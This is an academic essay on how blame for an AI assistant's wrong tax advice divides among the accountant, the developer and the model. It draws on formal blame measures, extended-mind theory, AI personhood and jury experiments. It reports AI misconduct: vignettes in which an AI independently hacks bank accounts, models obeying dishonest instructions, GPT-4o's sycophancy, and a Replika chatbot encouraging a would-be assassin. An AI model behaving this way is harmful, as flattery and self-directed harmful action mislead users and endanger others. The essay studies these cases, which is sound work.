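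The method can assign different shares to parties whose positions differ. Suppose an outdated handbook gave the accountant the same wrong rule as the assistant, and either source alone would have misled her. Checking the law would have been enough for her to prevent the fine. The developer and the handbook's publisher could have prevented it only if both had got the rule right. Her share is 2/3, and the developer and publisher each get 1/6. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, her missed check scores 1 and each source scores 1/2.

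Shares of this kind are better suited to dividing a bill, which somebody has to pay exactly once, than to dividing blame. If the deployer turns out to have been careless too, and could also have prevented the fine alone, the accountant's share in the original case falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though she was just as careless as before.

### From responsibility to blame

A degree of responsibility doesn't take into account what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which does. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But before firing, each thought there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

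A person's degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed before acting. To calculate it, we multiply her degree of responsibility in each situation she thought possible by the probability she gave that situation, then add the results. Suppose the accountant thought there was a 5% chance that the rule was wrong. If it was wrong, her failure to check would be decisive, and her degree of responsibility would be 1. If it was right, there would be no harm, and her degree of responsibility would be 0. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

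The developer has to consider its users as well as its product. Suppose it knew that the assistant gets 20% of such questions wrong and expected accountants to leave half of the wrong answers unchecked. It would then expect the assistant's error to cause an unlawful return in 10% of cases (0.20 × 0.50). Since the error would score 1 in those cases, the developer's degree of blame is 0.10.

These figures concern a single answer, so they don't mean that the developer is exactly twice as bad as the accountant. If the assistant answers 10,000 such questions, the developer should expect about 1,000 unlawful entries, while the accountant need only consider her own clients.

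### What they should have believed

An accountant who never considered that the assistant might be wrong would have a degree of blame of 0 if we used her actual beliefs, so using them would reward her for not thinking. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we use what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known of it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if we use the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

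The same change can apply to both parties in the van case. Suppose a competent accountant would have known about the 20% error rate, and the developer should have expected users to be less careful than it assumed. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant repeated its wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A developer might reasonably have planned for a similar rate, although accountants may do better than volunteers answering puzzles.

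| Whose blame, and on what belief | Calculation | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant, who thought 5% of such answers were wrong | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Accountant, who should have thought 20% were wrong | 0.20 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Developer, which expected users to miss half of the errors | 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Developer, which should have expected them to miss three-quarters | 0.20 × 0.75 | 0.15 |

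The accountant's score was lower than the developer's and is now higher. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what we expect each to know, which the measure can't determine. It is fair to use 20% for the accountant if the developer published the error rate, but if the developer kept it secret, 5% may have been a reasonable estimate, and she should not be blamed for what the developer withheld.

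We also have to avoid judging people by what they learned afterwards. Once the tax office has written to her, the accountant knows that the rule was wrong, and her score based on that knowledge would be 1. But we can properly use hindsight to estimate whether an act made any difference. Chockler and Halpern imagine a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. Similarly, we can learn little about the developer from a high error rate among accountants who use an assistant until we know how often they would have erred without it.

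*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a rule, based on what each party should have believed, for systems that pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. If the system flags a case and the reviewer gets it wrong, the reviewer is responsible. If the system gets a case wrong without flagging it, the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible. This holds even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake, because the system should always have considered asking for help.

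Their rule fits a system that acts without review in unflagged cases. It is too lenient towards the accountant in version B, who sees every answer before she files and knows she may check it even without a flag. It would still be reasonable to blame her more if the assistant had marked the rule about vans as uncertain.

### Costs, intentions and duties

Chockler and Halpern say that their measures do not capture moral responsibility, because the measures leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives she had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, try to add both. They compare what a person did with each thing she could have done instead. Her blame depends on how much more likely her choice made the harm, and on how much more she would have had to give up to choose the alternative. If Bob could have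 saved Tom only by giving up his own life, Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but we don't usually blame him for the death.

They express this as a formula, in which d is the difference in the probability of harm, c is the extra cost of the alternative (or 0 if it costs no more), and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action:

degree of blameworthiness = d × (N − c)/N

A person's overall score is the highest that any alternative produces. Suppose N is 100 and checking would have removed the accountant's 5% risk. If she only had to look up one rule, at an extra cost of 5, her score is 0.05 × (100 − 5)/100 = 0.0475, just under the 0.05 she would score if checking had no extra cost. If the only way to catch the error was to check every line of the return, at an extra cost of 80, her score falls to 0.01. A larger N gives costs less weight, and choosing N is a matter of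 judgment.

Comparing alternatives is especially useful for judging developers, because a company can't defend a careless product simply by showing that people did worse without it. If unaided accountants would file an unlawful deduction for a van 12% of the time, and accountants using the assistant do so 10% of the time, then releasing the assistant made the error less likely, and by that comparison the developer isn't to blame. But if an inexpensive warning would have reduced the figure to 5%, the developer is open to blame for leaving it out.

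Intention also matters. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a person intends a result, roughly, if she would have acted differently had her act not affected that result. The accountant would have used the assistant anyway, so she didn't intend the false deduction, whereas a client who orders an AI agent to invent deductions does intend them. Chockler and Halpern's measure could give both people the same score if they expected the same chance of harm. However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews work finding that people tend to rate intended and foreseeable acts as more blameworthy.

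Neither formula accounts for duties. If the client could have caught the mistake by reading the tax code, his failure to catch it was as decisive as the accountant's and would also score 1. But he paid her so that he wouldn't have to read it. Her duty comes from her profession and her promise to the client, and the developer's comes from selling a tool for a particular use. We need to know who owed what to whom before we can treat a decisive omission as a fault.

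### Responsibility without fault

Harm can occur even when nobody was careless. The client may be fined even if the developer tested the assistant thoroughly and the accountant checked as much as anyone could reasonably ask. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes a way to assign responsibility for harms caused by morally neutral acts. He treats the people, programs and organisations involved as nodes in a network, and holds every node that helped to cause the harm fully responsible by default, regardless of intent.

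He borrows the idea partly from strict liability, the legal doctrine that can make someone pay for damage without proof of fault, and partly from neural networks. When an artificial neural network gives a wrong output, training sends a correction back through its connections and adjusts them. Floridi wants a society to do something similar:

1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
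3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, unless there is a reason to make an exception.
4. Change the arrangements that led to the result, and repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

The participants should know in advance that all of them will be responsible, because this gives each a reason to restrain themselves and the others.

Floridi illustrates the default and the exceptions with two Dutch cases. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins two others, each of the three is entirely responsible, because each can easily fix the situation. On one river, the law allowed three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily have moved.

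The obvious objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks knowing the rule in advance makes up for some of the unfairness. He adds that the purpose of holding people responsible in this way is to prevent harm and encourage good, not to blame or punish.

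That reply makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means that Floridi is no longer assigning blame in the ordinary sense. People deserve blame only if they have done something that others may fairly resent. A careful accountant who has to help improve the system after an unforeseeable error has a new task, but she has done nothing that others may fairly resent. Floridi does call the agents "blameable" because they caused the harm, but causing harm is not enough to deserve blame.

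The Dutch cases support the same conclusion. The court distinguished the cyclists from the boats by asking who could easily have corrected the situation, which is a question of control. Once we make exceptions for people who lacked control, the remaining responsibility looks much more like ordinary fault.

The proposal is attractive as a method of prevention because it gives the developer, the deployer and the accountant each a reason to look for errors instead of waiting for the others. Floridi acknowledges, however, that some people will become too cautious and others will take advantage of their caution. For example, careful accountants might give up useful AI assistants that careless accountants would keep using.

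The network can also grow very large. If the wrong rule came from a forum post in the model's training data, the person who wrote the post helped to cause the fine. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* raises a general objection to distributed responsibility, which is that it doesn't tell us how to divide the responsibility, particularly when we don't know what everyone contributed. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after users interacted with it. One analysis held the designers, the developers and those who released the bot mainly responsible. According to the paper, there is no clear reason why the users who provoked Tay should be much less responsible. Giving everyone full responsibility by default avoids having to divide it, but the client still doesn't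 know whom to be angry with.

### Who answers for a system

Floridi divides responsibility among the parts of a network. Cash's *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) raises the possibility that the system as a whole could be responsible, alongside the person or in her place, if her reasons for acting belong to a wider system of which she is only a part.

Cash draws on feminist philosophers who reject the idea that autonomous people decide alone. On their view, other people and institutions can support a person's autonomy or undermine it. For the accountant, it therefore matters whether her firm gave her time to check returns and whether the deployer's product made checking easy. If they left her no realistic opportunity to check, her failure is less serious. But we can say this and still treat her, the firm and the deployer as separate parties. In *Cognition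 without borders*, Cash later presents socially and culturally distributed cognition as a "third wave" of theory, less centred on the individual than earlier work on extended minds.

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, distinguishes extended systems, in which a person at the centre uses a well-integrated tool to carry out her intentions, from distributed systems, which have no central controller, such as a large laboratory full of researchers and instruments. He thinks that an extended system can be an agent, unlike many distributed systems, but that only its human controller can be held responsible for what it does.

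Heersmink argues against the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson, who holds that a person and an artifact can be responsible together. Hanson points out that we sometimes punish such a pair by separating it, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence. Heersmink replies that only the driver suffers from the separation, because it makes no difference to the car whether anyone uses it.

The controller can share the blame with the developer. When Apple introduced its own maps program in 2012, errors in it sent drivers heading for an airport in Alaska onto a taxiway, and others in Australia into a national park. Heersmink thinks that if someone had come to harm, the designers would have been responsible, and so, to some degree, would users who followed the directions without any scepticism, but not the maps themselves. Likewise, the accountant and the assistant's developer can both be at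 fault.

Heersmink also accepts that a group can share responsibility. If a team of engineers discusses whether to release an air-control system with a known bug, and the system then causes harm, the whole team may be responsible. He is less convincing about faulty equipment. In one of his examples, a navy ship hits a rock because a sailor failed to calibrate a navigation instrument, and the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility. If the instrument had malfunctioned instead, he thinks none of them would be responsible, because the accident was beyond human control. That may clear everyone on board, but whoever made or maintained the instrument could have been careless.

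Blame is also hard to divide when the parts of a system are too closely joined to tell apart. *The Over-Extended Mind?* describes systems in which each component changes how all the others behave, and argues that this may make it impossible to hold any of them responsible. A walking stick can be part of such a system when its user is practised. An accountant and an assistant exchange questions and answers that she and the developer can both read later, so they can usually find out where the wrong rule came from. This would be harder if the assistant completed her sentences as she typed. Even then, we could ask who chose to work this way and who designed the product, without working out what each contributed to every sentence.

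### Whether the model can hold a share

The people and companies involved may all deserve blame, but the model produced the wrong rule. If it could deserve blame too, it would be another party to consider.

The case against blaming the model rests partly on whether it understands moral reasons. *Moral zombies*, which argues that algorithms are not moral agents, bases responsibility on the capacities to govern oneself and to respond to reasons. A model can explain why it is wrong to mislead a client, but sceptics deny that this means it grasps the wrong as a reason to act differently, as someone who cared what happened to the client would. Good answers to moral questions don't settle the dispute, because sceptics already accept that a model can give them.

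The other part of the case is that a model has nothing to lose. Blame normally invites someone to feel guilty, apologise or make amends, and punishment takes away something the wrongdoer values. A developer can retrain a model to stop making an error, but this works whether or not the model deserves blame. It is also unclear whether we would be blaming the model's stored parameters, the copy that answered the accountant, or the whole line of versions sold under one name. By the time the fine arrives, the developer may have withdrawn the version that made the mistake.

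Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, use the theory of the extended mind to defend the possibility of responsible machines. If a human mind can consist of a brain, tools and their interactions, they see no reason why every mind must include a brain, so a wholly artificial system might also have knowledge and a mind. Together with the idea that groups can have intentions, this would make a responsible AI system conceptually possible. Their argument depends on the theory of the extended mind, and they don't claim that any existing system is responsible.

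The step from extended minds to artificial ones is open to doubt. Otto's notebook counts as part of a mind because of the role it plays for Otto, so it doesn't follow that a collection of notebooks without an Otto would have a mind. Defenders of artificial minds would need to show that something else in the system can fill Otto's role.

Companies provide a better argument for including the model. A company has no feelings of its own, but List and Pettit think it can be responsible if it can judge its options and control what it does. If they are right, it is hard to see why a lack of feelings should exclude an AI system that met the same conditions. One answer is that a company includes people who can understand a complaint and feel ashamed of what they did together. *Find the Gap* similarly holds that autonomous systems are not moral agents but the people who design and operate them are,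 and that we blame those people to make them act more responsibly.

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* considers an approach based on the purpose of blame. If that purpose is to improve future conduct, perhaps we could blame anything whose conduct improves in response. This makes it easier for a model to qualify for blame, but it comes close to equating blame with correction. We adjust a faulty thermostat so that it will work better, without thinking it deserved the adjustment.

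Even if a model could be blameworthy, that would not automatically make the accountant or the developer less blameworthy. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, adding another party whose act was decisive does not change the existing parties' scores. Similarly, if an employer carelessly hires a thief to guard a warehouse, the thief can be blamed, but the employer was still careless.

### Personhood as a bundle of duties

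*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical purposes. The society can confer some of these without the others, so an AI system could have a duty to pay for certain harms without having a right to vote. The society wouldn't first have to settle what the system really is, including whether it is conscious.

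Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is in a distant country or hidden behind several companies. Courts can therefore arrest the ship itself, without having to believe it is conscious, and sell it or its cargo to pay a claim if the owner doesn't appear. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be no human to sue, but a court could seize its money or stop its software from running.

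For this to work, the system needs an "address", meaning a stable way to identify it and impose consequences on it. Just as a company has a registered name and office, an AI system might have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity. This would identify which system a claim is against, though somebody would still have to decide whether it keeps the same identity after an update.

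The accountant's assistant needs such a status much less than the ownerless system does, because its developer and deployer are easy to find. Giving the assistant its own duty to pay could even make matters worse, because a company might set it up as a separate legal person with very little money and then direct injured clients to it. A lawmaker could prevent this by requiring insurance or by keeping the company liable as well, but the client would then benefit from those requirements rather than from the assistant's status.

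A duty to pay would not show that the assistant deserved blame. Leibo and colleagues would probably not be troubled by this, since they regard moral language as a way of enforcing norms and reject the search for deeper facts about who is a person. But the distinction has the kind of practical consequences they care about. A client who has been compensated may still want to know whether anyone was careless and whether to trust the same accountant next year.

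## How onlookers divide the blame in experiments

A juror who heard the accountant's case would probably form an opinion about who was at fault without calculating anyone's degree of blame. Psychologists study such opinions by asking participants to read short stories, called vignettes, and rate the characters. Researchers can test whether a detail affects the ratings by changing it and giving the new version to other people.

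### An AI that hacks a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five vignette studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In most of the stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants in Britain and the United States rated how much each party was to blame, how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them, and how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party was rated on its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

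About 160 people took part in the second study. When Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, participants gave him an average of 86.7 for blame and the AI 47.4. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack the bank, he averaged 49.7 and the AI 73.7. The difference fits the control and knowledge conditions, since Brown chose the crime in the first story but knew nothing about it in the second. The first story also called him "a malicious user", which may have exaggerated the difference somewhat.

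In another version, Brown gave the AI no instruction. He told it about his political ideas and his wish to fund a campaign, and it decided by itself to acquire money and influence. Participants rated his blame at 49.4 and the AI's at 73.2, almost the same as when he had asked for money. Perhaps they saw little difference between a wish and a vague request, or perhaps many were unsure and chose the middle of the scale. Their ratings of Brown's blame varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 30 points in both versions, so an average near 50 does not mean that the typical participant thought him half to blame.

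Like the Brown who asked only for money, the accountant wanted nothing unlawful. But in versions A and B she could see the rule about the van before she filed, whereas nothing in Brown's story suggests that he saw the AI's plan.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

In the third study, another 160 people read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Together, the second and third studies show how much people blamed a human and an AI in the same roles.

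| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asked the other only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human received between 20 and 40 points more than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions, so a human who obeys a criminal order seems to share its purpose in a way an AI does not. That assumption was reasonable for the models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, which obeyed dishonest instructions more often than people did. But it doesn't explain why the AI also received less blame for giving the order. Participants may have thought Brown could easily have come up with the idea himself. They may also have found the story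 hard to take seriously, since the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign.

When the roles are swapped, Brown is closer to the accountant's position because he carries out what an AI has proposed. When the AI proposed the crime itself, he received 87.1, about as much blame as when the crime was his own idea. But he knew he was hacking a bank, so he lacked the accountant's excuse of ignorance.

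### Adding a developer or a second component

The fourth study added the developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the AI properly. The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

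| Story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in story |
| The same, with a developer | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, with the AI in two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | not in story |
| User asks only for money | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in story |
| The same, with a developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| The same, with the AI in two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | not in story |

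When Brown asked only for money, adding the developer lowered his blame by 13 points. The AI's blame fell by about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The drop in Brown's blame is odd, because the story with the developer also gave him a new fault. He left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. Participants who read this story also thought the losses more likely to have happened without him (57.4, against 41.0 in the story with no developer). They may have reasoned that such a poorly tested system would eventually have done damage, whoever was using it.

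Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to test the system as for ignoring its test results, even though they thought a developer with test results could better foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). Their judgments of blame fit the view of some philosophers that blameworthy ignorance is a poor excuse.

Splitting the AI had an even larger effect on Brown's rating. His blame for asking for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although he had done the same thing and the story involved no additional person.

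Both falls may be partly due to the later stories leaving out a detail from the second study, that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. The first study also left out the campaign, and its 50 participants rated his blame at 45.0. Measured from that figure, adding the developer lowered his blame by only about 9 points, while splitting the AI still lowered it by about 17.

The total blame participants assigned rose as the story included more parties. When Brown asked only for money, the average ratings add up to about 123 for him and the AI, and to about 187 when the story also includes the developer. But Brown's own rating fell as the story included others, so participants did not judge each party entirely on its own conduct. Their ratings therefore fit neither Chockler and Halpern's measure nor a division of a fixed total into shares.

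### Assistants that only advise

Brown's AI hacked the bank itself, whereas the accountant's assistant in versions A and B only gives advice. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had already studied how people judge this more limited kind of assistant. They gave 746 people a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver had an AI assistant that could help by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Depending on the version, the assistant was active or inactive, and the driver crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

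After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the assistant's. When the driver avoided the crash, having the assistant active lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, so people held the two about equally responsible. The assistant therefore received much more credit than blame. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

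Participants also said that the assistant was a tool, and people don't usually hold tools responsible. To find out whether people would treat any warning system the same way, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people a version of the crash story in which the system had no AI. They found no significant change in how responsible people held the driver or the system when the system was active. But the driver's rating still fell by 17 points, so the evidence that AI in particular reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker than the evidence that people assign responsibility to the AI.

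Ratings cost participants nothing, and people may be harsher or kinder when their own money is at stake. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, therefore had 633 Americans judge real decisions and let them pay to punish the people who made them. Each decision-maker had chosen either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the options. Each judge could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker.

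Judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who chose selfishly without advice and 4.34 points punishing those who had read advice to be selfish. The advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The punishment was almost the same whether the advice came from an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35), although the judges considered people who followed selfish AI advice somewhat more responsible than those who followed a human's.

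Judges were harshest, at 6.12 points, when someone had ignored advice to be generous. By analogy, people might judge the accountant more severely if the assistant had marked its rule as uncertain and she had filed anyway. The finding that judges were more lenient when someone followed bad advice is harder to apply to her, because the selfish participants knew what they were doing to the charity. Advice could only make their choice seem less their own. The accountant's assistant also misled her about the facts, which is a different and often better excuse.

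### Credit and blame for AI-written text

Having an assistant reduced the credit Longin and colleagues' driver received more than it reduced the blame. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that something similar should hold for people who use language models to write. On traditional accounts, someone can deserve blame for a harm she didn't intend just because she was careless, but she deserves credit for something good only if she puts in effort, shows talent or makes a sacrifice. A model can remove the need for effort and talent without removing the need for care, so a person who publishes its text may deserve full blame if the text is harmful and little credit if it is useful.

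They expect this to lead to "achievement gaps", in which people and models produce valuable work that nobody can claim as an achievement. The accountant would get little credit for hundreds of correct returns but would be blamed for the wrong one. But using a model can take skill. If she notices an unusual deduction, questions the assistant and corrects it, she has shown the ability that her clients pay for. The argument is strongest for someone who just copies the assistant's answers.

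Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees and whether personalising the model matters. They analysed answers collected from 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each person read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post by hand, uses a standard model such as ChatGPT, or uses a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

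Robin received more credit for a useful post when the model was personalised, by 14 points in Britain and about 18 in the United States and Singapore. In China the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant. Robin's credit with the personalised model was not significantly lower than for writing by hand in Britain, the United States or China. Earp and colleagues had no usable figures for handwritten posts from Singapore because a programming error had shown those participants information about language models.

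Personalisation made little difference to blame. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, Robin's blame differed by less than 4 points between the two models, and the difference was not significant. One American said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Chinese participants blamed Robin 5 points more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with the technology and their attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing by hand, which nobody had predicted.

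Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people treat a personalised model as part of its user. The results for credit are what we would expect if they did. One participant from Singapore explained that the model was based on "Robin's own work", and others said that the post would not have existed without it. But they may simply have been rewarding Robin for the earlier writing. A photographer can deserve some credit for a collage that someone else makes from her pictures, even if that person is not part of her mind.

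The results for blame are harder to interpret. If people saw the personalised model as part of Robin and also accepted the ownership argument, they should have blamed Robin more for its errors. They mostly didn't, but in every version Robin published the post after only a quick skim, and that carelessness could have justified the blame whichever model Robin used. A better test would describe a user who checked the post properly and still missed the disinformation, so that any extra blame for using a personalised model would be easier to see.

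Training a model on someone's writing also differs from the close coupling in version B. Robin's model was trained on Robin's past work, but the story leaves out whether Robin uses it every day or trusts it out of habit. The accountant uses her assistant every day, but its information about tax law comes from elsewhere, so people might give her less credit than Robin for what it gets right.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

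Many participants in these experiments blamed the AI, but an American court can't find an AI system at fault, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated how jurors reassign that blame. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI. In each case, the jurors divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

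About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 10% to the victim. Removing the AI lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%, although we might have expected the AI's share to go to the deployer, which had put the system into use.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim. This is partly because a juror who keeps the remaining parties in the same proportion has to raise all their percentages. But in 27% of the answers, the user or victim received more than a proportional increase. In the accountant's case, such jurors could shift the blame they felt the AI deserved onto her, or even onto the client who paid the fine.

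Requiring the blame to total 100% makes this problem more likely. A participant who stops rating the AI must then give its share to the others, even if she thinks none of them deserves it. With Carro and Lagnado's separate scales, she could leave everyone else's blame as it was.

### Intuitions and desert

These intuitions have practical effects whether or not they are right. Members of the public serve on juries, and new laws are easier to pass and enforce when people think they are fair. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Professional norms may follow public opinion too. If clients blame an accountant for every error in a return she prepared with AI, her profession has a reason to require checks.

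The ratings may not show who deserves blame. Describing Brown's AI as two components did not change what he knew, wanted or could control. If blame depends on those things, he deserved the same amount in both stories, so at least one of the average ratings must be wrong.

The ratings for the AI are also ambiguous. Some participants may have believed that it deserved moral criticism, while others may have been rating how large a part it played or expressing anger at what had happened. One juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave an AI system 20% of the fault for revealing confidential text, but explained that it was up to the deployer to teach it not to, which sounds more like a complaint about the company. Jurors who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI in the cases. The average rating of 73.7 for Brown's AI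 is therefore weak evidence that people consider it a moral agent, and even weaker evidence that it is one.

A philosopher who follows Strawson might give such findings more weight, because Strawson explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment. But a good excuse can remove resentment, so even on this view a first reaction can be mistaken. Participants who read a few paragraphs and then rate blame on a slider have little chance to reconsider.

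Onlookers judge deliberate wrongdoing most consistently. Brown's average rating was between 86.7 and 92.9 whenever he ordered the hacking, whoever else was in the story. When he asked only for money, his average ranged from 28.2 to 49.7 depending on how the researchers described the events. The accountant meant no harm either, so a jury's view of her may also depend heavily on how her case is described. Her lawyer would have a reason to describe the assistant as a language model, a memory and a search tool that each contributed to the error, while the developer's lawyer would do better to call it a single tool that she chose to trust.

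## The developer's share in ethics, contract and law

The developer trained the assistant that got the rule about the van wrong. The developer also shaped the tone of the assistant's answers, decided when to update it and wrote any warnings that came with it. A developer can be careful about some of these things and careless about others, and these kinds of carelessness don't all reduce the accountant's blame in the same way.

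### How often the model is wrong

A developer decides how to train and test its model and which jobs to sell it for. It can't predict that this accountant will get a wrong answer about this van, but it can foresee kinds of error that a single user would hardly notice. Suppose the assistant gets one vehicle deduction in 200 wrong. An accountant who asks about 100 vehicles a year will get a wrong answer about once every two years, and she may not recognise it. The developer could probably discover the problem by testing the assistant on a few thousand questions.

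The accountant has a better excuse if the assistant's errors are rare, because a long run of good answers gave her a reason to trust it. If it were wrong about every fifth vehicle, two years of use should have taught her to check. The developer may also have been careful if errors are rare, so in some cases nobody is much to blame. But the developer is at fault if it knew that errors were concentrated in one area, such as vehicles, and kept selling the assistant for that work without a warning.

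### A manner that invites trust

Through training and the standing instructions they give a model, developers influence whether its answers present a wrong rule with doubt or with complete assurance. They can also measure this, for instance by asking the same question neutrally and then with a hint at the answer the user wants.

Suppose the accountant types, "I can deduct the whole van this year, can't I?" A model that tends to agree may confirm a mistake it would have corrected if she had asked neutrally. In that case the mistake began with her, and the developer contributed by removing a chance to catch it.

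Developers know about this tendency, usually called sycophancy. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its model GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". By then at the latest, OpenAI could foresee that some users would get agreement when they needed correction. The article also mentions an analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but this is weaker evidence because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions.

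Companies also invite people to rely on their products. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, quotes OpenAI's promise that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes". A company that encourages people to use an assistant constantly, and to let it remember their affairs, is encouraging them to meet the coupling conditions. It can foresee that many of them will stop checking, so it can't fairly put all the blame on them when they do. The accountant has a partial excuse if the assistant sounded certain without good grounds, but less of one if she worded her questions to get the answer she wanted.

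### Delusions that a user and a chatbot build together

People often say that a chatbot hallucinates when it invents a fact. Osler argues that people can also hallucinate *with* a chatbot. In her view, thinking is spread, to varying degrees, across a person and the tools and people they rely on. A false belief or memory can therefore arise from, and belong to, the interaction between a user and a chatbot. Osler calls this a distributed delusion, using "delusion" broadly to cover more than clinical illness.

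In the simpler cases, the chatbot introduces the error. Osler imagines LLM-Otto, who uses a chatbot with a memory instead of a notebook. He asks it for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist. If the chatbot also generates a picture of him there, he may come to remember a visit that never happened. In version B of the accountant's case, the wrong rule also came from the assistant.

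In other cases, the user brings the false belief and the chatbot strengthens it. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a Sith assassin, a *Star Wars* villain, and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In late 2021 he discussed the plan for weeks with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan wise, and when he thought about acting early, it assured him that the plan was still viable. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and a police officer stopped him. Doctors judged that he was psychotic, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

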